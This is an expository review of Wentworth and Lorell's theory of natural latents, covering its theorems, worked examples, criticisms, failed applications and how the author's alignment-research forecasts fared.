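Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may explain those predictions with quite different latent variables. Alice wants to know which of her latents Bob is certain to be able to recover from his own. The answer depends on two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once one knows the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
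- **Redundancy:** one can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation ensures it includes everything the two parts share, and redundancy ensures it includes nothing else. For two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent, since the chunks are independent given the temperature, and either chunk alone is enough to measure it.

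The central theorem is that any variable M that meets the mediation condition determines any variable R that meets the redundancy condition. When both conditions hold exactly, the proof is short:

1. Since one can work out R from either part, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = R and f₂(X₂) = R.
2. Suppose M has the value m. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
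3. But both of these are R, so R is independent of itself. For every possible value r, P(R = r | m) = P(R = r | m) × P(R = r | m).
4. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Given m, each value of R is therefore either certain or impossible, which means that M determines R.

Suppose a referee tosses a coin and writes the result, S, at the top of two cards. The referee then tosses a new coin for each card and writes the results, U and V, at the bottom. The first card reads (S, U) and the second reads (S, V), so the cards share exactly one bit.

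S is a natural latent because anyone can read it from either card and the cards have nothing else in common. The pair (S, U) meets the mediation condition, since someone who knows the whole first card learns nothing more about the second by looking at the first again. But it fails the redundancy condition, because nobody can read U from the second card. If Alice used (S, U) as her latent and Bob used (S, V), Bob could not recover U. If Alice used S instead, Bob could recover it from (S, V), (S, U), or any other variable that explains why the cards match.

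By the same reasoning, natural latents are the only latents with this guarantee. Bob can always use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because each mediates. So a latent that Alice can be sure he will recover must be readable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents for the same two parts, each can work out the other's.

This is a precise answer to when translation between minds is possible, but it has two limits. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity has the same value whichever part it is calculated from and accounts for everything the parts share. Many pairs of parts have no useful latent of this kind. The theorem also does not show that minds will learn natural latents where they exist.

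### When the conditions hold only roughly

Most real examples meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far each condition is from holding exactly. For redundancy, they use the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one part. If a latent M meets the mediation condition to within a small error and a latent R meets the redundancy condition to within another, then M determines R to within the first error plus twice the second.

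The room with a sensor at each end, from the discussion of conditional independence, shows why the size of the error matters. The state of the room, hot or cold, mediates exactly between the two readings. But each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, so one reading leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the state. The theorem then guarantees only that another agent's latent will determine the state to within 0.94 bits, which is almost useless because the state contains only one bit. With 11 sensors at each end, the uncertainty left by one end's readings falls to about 0.0015 bits and the guarantee becomes very strong.

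In the paper's example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so the bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits. The guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 instead of 1,000 separate parts.

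These bounds address one of the most damaging early criticisms. Soares reviewed Wentworth's mathematics and found that a central theorem applied only to infinitely many variables. He constructed an example in which the infinite case was not the limit of the finite cases, and objected that there are only finitely many windows in the world. Wentworth acknowledged that the finite case was harder than he had expected. By the end of 2024 he thought natural latents had basically solved the problem, and the 2025 theorems do apply to finite systems.

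They still assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the two parts, and a tiny disagreement can undo the guarantee. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are computer files, each containing a million random-looking bits. Bob is certain they are unrelated. Alice agrees, except that she allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that one is a copy of the other. Alice's and Bob's probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001.

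Bob needs no latent. Alice's latent is blank if the files differ and contains the whole file if they match. It meets both conditions to within about 0.01 bits. But the files match one time in a thousand, and the latent then contains a million bits, so it contains 1,000 bits on average. Bob's model has nothing from which to recover them.

This matters even though Alice's latent is blank 99.9% of the time, because Wentworth's own standard is stricter than being right most of the time. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he argues that an approximation is harmless if it is good everywhere. If a measure is always within ε of what someone really wants, then maximizing the measure gives a result within 2ε of the best. Disaster comes when the measure fails completely in some region, as when Soviet planners rewarded a nail factory for the number of nails and got useless tacks. A concept that translates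 well except in rare circumstances fails this test, because a powerful AI might bring those circumstances about.

### Copies, successors and markets

When two machines run copies of the same program, the program is a natural latent. An observer who doesn't know the program can read it from either machine, and once the observer knows it, the remaining details of the two machines, such as electrical noise, are unrelated to each other. Any other observer who makes the same predictions and can explain why the machines match must have some variable that determines the program.

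This improves on Wentworth's 2020 test, which depended on whether any low-level details were correlated, because the theory can now distinguish resemblances that matter to a decision from those that don't. When two teams separately discover the same winning strategy, an observer can read the strategy from either program, so the strategy is the natural latent, and it determines both choices. For the cooperating and defecting programs that share a mathematics library, the natural latent is the library, which contains no information about either choice.

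A causal decision theorist and a functional decision theorist can both accept these theorems and still disagree about what a copy should do, because the theorems cover only the probabilities of what happens, not what would happen if the program produced a different output.

A copy that knows its own source code faces a further difficulty. Natural latents depend on a probability distribution, and this copy gives its program a probability of 1. Because no uncertainty remains, a latent that contains no information trivially meets both conditions for a natural latent. The shared program can reappear in the copy's own reasoning only if the copy has logical uncertainty about the program's output. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has the same difficulty. The theory of natural latents would need to be combined with something like logical induction before such an agent could use it.

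The clearest benefit for reflection is to an agent that replaces its model of the world. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the natural latents of an old theory carry over to a new one if the new theory makes the same predictions about the two parts and explains how they interact. An agent that stated its goals in terms of natural latents could therefore recover them from its successor's model. This partly solves the problem of ontological crises, which was on Wentworth's original list. However, agents usually adopt a new model because it predicts better, so its predictions will differ from the old one's, and the example of the two files shows that close agreement is not always enough. The theorem also gives the successor no reason to pursue the recovered goals.

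Soares's review gives a case where abstraction seems to depend on decision theory rather than the reverse. Wentworth had argued that markets were a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a market can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose a stranger offers two traders, Dana and Evan, a deal in which Dana loses $1 and Evan gains $3. Dana refuses. The stranger then offers a deal in which Dana gains $3 and Evan loses $1, and Evan refuses. If they had accepted both deals, each would have gained $2.

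Soares replied that capable traders would accept both deals and settle up between themselves. If they couldn't, they could sign a contract before learning whom a deal would favour. For example, if a coin toss picks the deal, a promise to accept it is worth $1 on average to each of them (half of $3 minus half of $1). Traders who follow the kind of decision theory Soares favours would not need the contract. The situation has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, in which an agent does well on average by accepting a loss it could refuse.

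According to Soares, Wentworth changed his view during the conversation. The example poses a problem for the claim that abstraction comes first, because whether Dana and Evan together behave like a single agent with one goal depends on how each of them makes decisions. Someone would need to know their decision theory to judge whether that high-level description is valid.

### Dividing the world and reading the code

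Some criticisms of the earlier mathematics also apply to natural latents, including one about how to divide a system into parts. Suppose two particles are either both near the left end of a track or both near the right end. You can tell which end they are at from the position of either particle, so that information is redundant. But a physicist might describe the same system by the midpoint between the particles and the distance separating them. In that description, only the midpoint shows which end they are at, so the information is no longer redundant, even though the system is the same.

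Wentworth replied to Chan, Lang and Jenner that physics provides a strongly preferred division, because causes act locally and it makes sense to group things close together in space and time. The reviewers were not fully convinced, since midpoints and distances are among the most ordinary quantities in physics. The 2025 paper leaves the question open by assuming that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to divide what they observe.

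Another criticism is that these theorems don't account for the computation needed to extract information. An encrypted message may contain all the information in the original, even though no feasible computation could recover it. Similarly, Bob's latent might determine Alice's even if nobody could carry out the translation. This is a serious gap in Wentworth's plan to retarget an AI's search, because the plan requires people to find a usable concept inside the AI. Wentworth completely agreed with this criticism in 2023 and said he was already working on it, but the natural form for representing a concept was still an open problem at the end of 2025.

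The smallness of summaries was also hard to explain. Wentworth hoped to extend the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, an old result from statistics, to show that natural abstractions lead to particularly simple probability distributions. Soares objected that the theorem assumes a small summary exists, and that the important question is why small summaries are so common. Wentworth agreed that he had overlooked a large gap. In December 2022 he reported a satisfying proof of a related result, but by March 2023 he had found that the proof was wrong and thought there was an 80% chance that the result itself was false.

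This episode is a reason to be cautious about Wentworth's reports of progress. He had described the core theory as 80% complete. Chan, Lang and Jenner disputed this at the time, and the later discovery of natural latents suggests they were right. In his defence, Wentworth said he avoids making an idea fully formal until he is confident he has the right formal version, because premature definitions lead researchers astray. That is a sensible way to explore a new subject, but it makes it hard for anyone else to tell how much he has established.

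The same reviewers questioned whether abstraction has to come first. They noted that people did a great deal of useful work on probability without measure theory, which supplies its rigorous foundations. They took this to show that a subject can progress without a theory of the concept underlying it, but did not think it refuted Wentworth's argument.

### Attempts to use the theory

In *The Plan*, at the end of 2021, Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate within about six months, so that engineers could apply them to neural networks while he moved on to other problems. A year later, he reported that this basically hadn't happened.

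Wentworth and another researcher, Jeffery Andrade, each tried to calculate the natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. People who watch it easily recognize stable objects and moving shapes, which makes it an obvious test case. Both attempts failed. Wentworth had more success with a small network that generates images of handwritten digits, where he calculated abstractions that were natural in a limited, local sense. He later explained that he had set a low standard for success in this experiment, which was to change anything in the image in any natural way.

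The most ambitious attempt began in late 2023, after the work on natural latents had removed what Wentworth considered the main theoretical barrier. He and Lorell tried to build an image editor on top of a standard image-generating network. They hoped that natural latents inside the network would match human concepts, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. They deliberately tried the easiest and crudest method at every step. After three to four months the editor did not work very well and they had learned little about why, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake.

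Wentworth and Lorell then spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. Engineers who simulate fluids have to choose by hand which large-scale quantities to track, and a good theory of abstraction should make it possible to find those quantities automatically. If that worked, software based on it could make existing simulators obsolete. By the end of 2024 the project had produced nothing notable, and they had started another project with an image generator.

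They prefer images to language because words are already high-level human abstractions, and Wentworth wants to find out how abstractions arise from something closer to the physical world. Other researchers replied that networks probably learn from text and images by much the same laws, so language models would serve just as well for many questions.

These failures are weak evidence against the theory, because a crude implementation can fail for many reasons. But they mean that nobody has yet used natural latents to do something that was impossible without them. Wentworth noted in 2022 that theory that advances faster than practice may be losing touch with reality. He wasn't very worried then, because the difference from his expectations was small.

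### Whether different minds share abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis could be true even if the mathematics is incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell cite several kinds of evidence that different systems commonly converge on similar concepts. Researchers have found many human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can often merge different networks into one that works. A 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely converge on common representations.

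Other experiments found important differences between networks trained on the same task. In 2019 McCoy, Min and Linzen reported that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently to new cases. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine elements of a mathematical group. The networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order. These experiments used older or very small networks, so they may reveal little about the most capable models. They still show that a shared environment does not always produce shared concepts.

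Wentworth and Lorell explain informally why convergence should happen. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything two parts share, so a system that predicts one part from the other through a narrow channel benefits from representing the latent. It is also the largest variable that one can read from every part, so a system that must keep working when some of its inputs fail benefits from tracking it. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a theorem about what training or evolution will produce.

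Soares instead guesses that a definition weak enough to include windows and trees will allow a great many natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind uses will depend on its architecture, training and goals. The evidence so far is compatible with both his view and Wentworth's.

Critics question even the standard example, temperature. To derive the laws of heat from the motion of molecules, a physicist has to decide how coarsely to describe the gas and make an assumption about the early state of the universe, so on their view temperature partly reflects an observer's choices. Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that such choices matter little, because any uncertainty about the molecules grows exponentially with each collision. Even a superintelligence would soon have only the energy, volume and number of molecules to predict from. The argument is convincing for a gas in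 a box, but trees and people are far from equilibrium, and nobody has shown that anything similar holds for them.

### The five-year forecast and the missing pieces

In 2021 Wentworth forecast that researchers studying agency and alignment would have a general roadmap and set of tools within about five years. At the very least, he expected to have a workable approach of his own by then, whether or not anyone else adopted it. He gave his whole plan a better than even chance of working in time.

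A year later he thought progress was on schedule, and he gave a 40% chance that alignment researchers would converge within one to two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks. At the end of 2024 he wrote that he had largely given up hope that the field would make such a shift soon. His probability of a good outcome had fallen below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they would have to become three to four times as productive to be on track, though he also said their results far exceeded what he would have expected from two people in 2020.

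With one year of the five left, the 2025 update described natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the central problem. The forecast about the field has therefore failed by Wentworth's own account. His more modest prediction about himself is harder to judge. He has a definition that other people can use and test, but he lacks the measuring instrument that was supposed to make experiments possible.

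The open problems in the update show some limits of natural latents, which can identify the variables that should appear in a high-level law but not the law that connects them. Natural latents are also not enough to fill in low-level details. Someone might know everything that distant parts of a forest have in common and still be unable to reconstruct one small patch, because the patch also has to fit the ground and branches at its edges.

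Wentworth asked why nearly all technical diagrams have the same form. One commenter suggested that people draw them only for things simple enough for a human to follow. No diagram explains why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, for example, because the answer depends on a huge number of interactions at once. If this is right, the diagrams' common form has more to do with human memory than with the world.

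The theory of how minds acquire abstractions is at an even earlier stage. Wentworth thinks that singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible solutions, is probably a necessary foundation. Another commenter pointed out that the basic version of that theory describes an ideal learner that compares every possible solution, whereas real networks improve in small steps from their current state. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, a network taking small steps will practically never find it. If the network can learn the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, the task becomes exponentially easier. Two minds in the same environment might therefore reach different solutions and end up with different concepts, even if one set of concepts would be best for both.

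Other researchers have begun to develop related theories. The overview page *Natural abstractions* lists *Condensation: a theory of concepts* by Sam Eisenstat, a piece by Demski on the same theory, and a paper by Garrabrant and colleagues on causality between levels of abstraction. Causality between levels is close to what an agent needs to compare its options, and natural latents do not address it. Two of the people who argued that reflection should come early also take an interest in abstraction, but this does not settle whether reflection or abstraction should come first.

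Faster ways of proving theorems would help with only some of this work. Most of the questions on the 2025 list, such as what makes one representation more natural than another, still need the right definitions before anyone can state them as precise conjectures and try to prove them.
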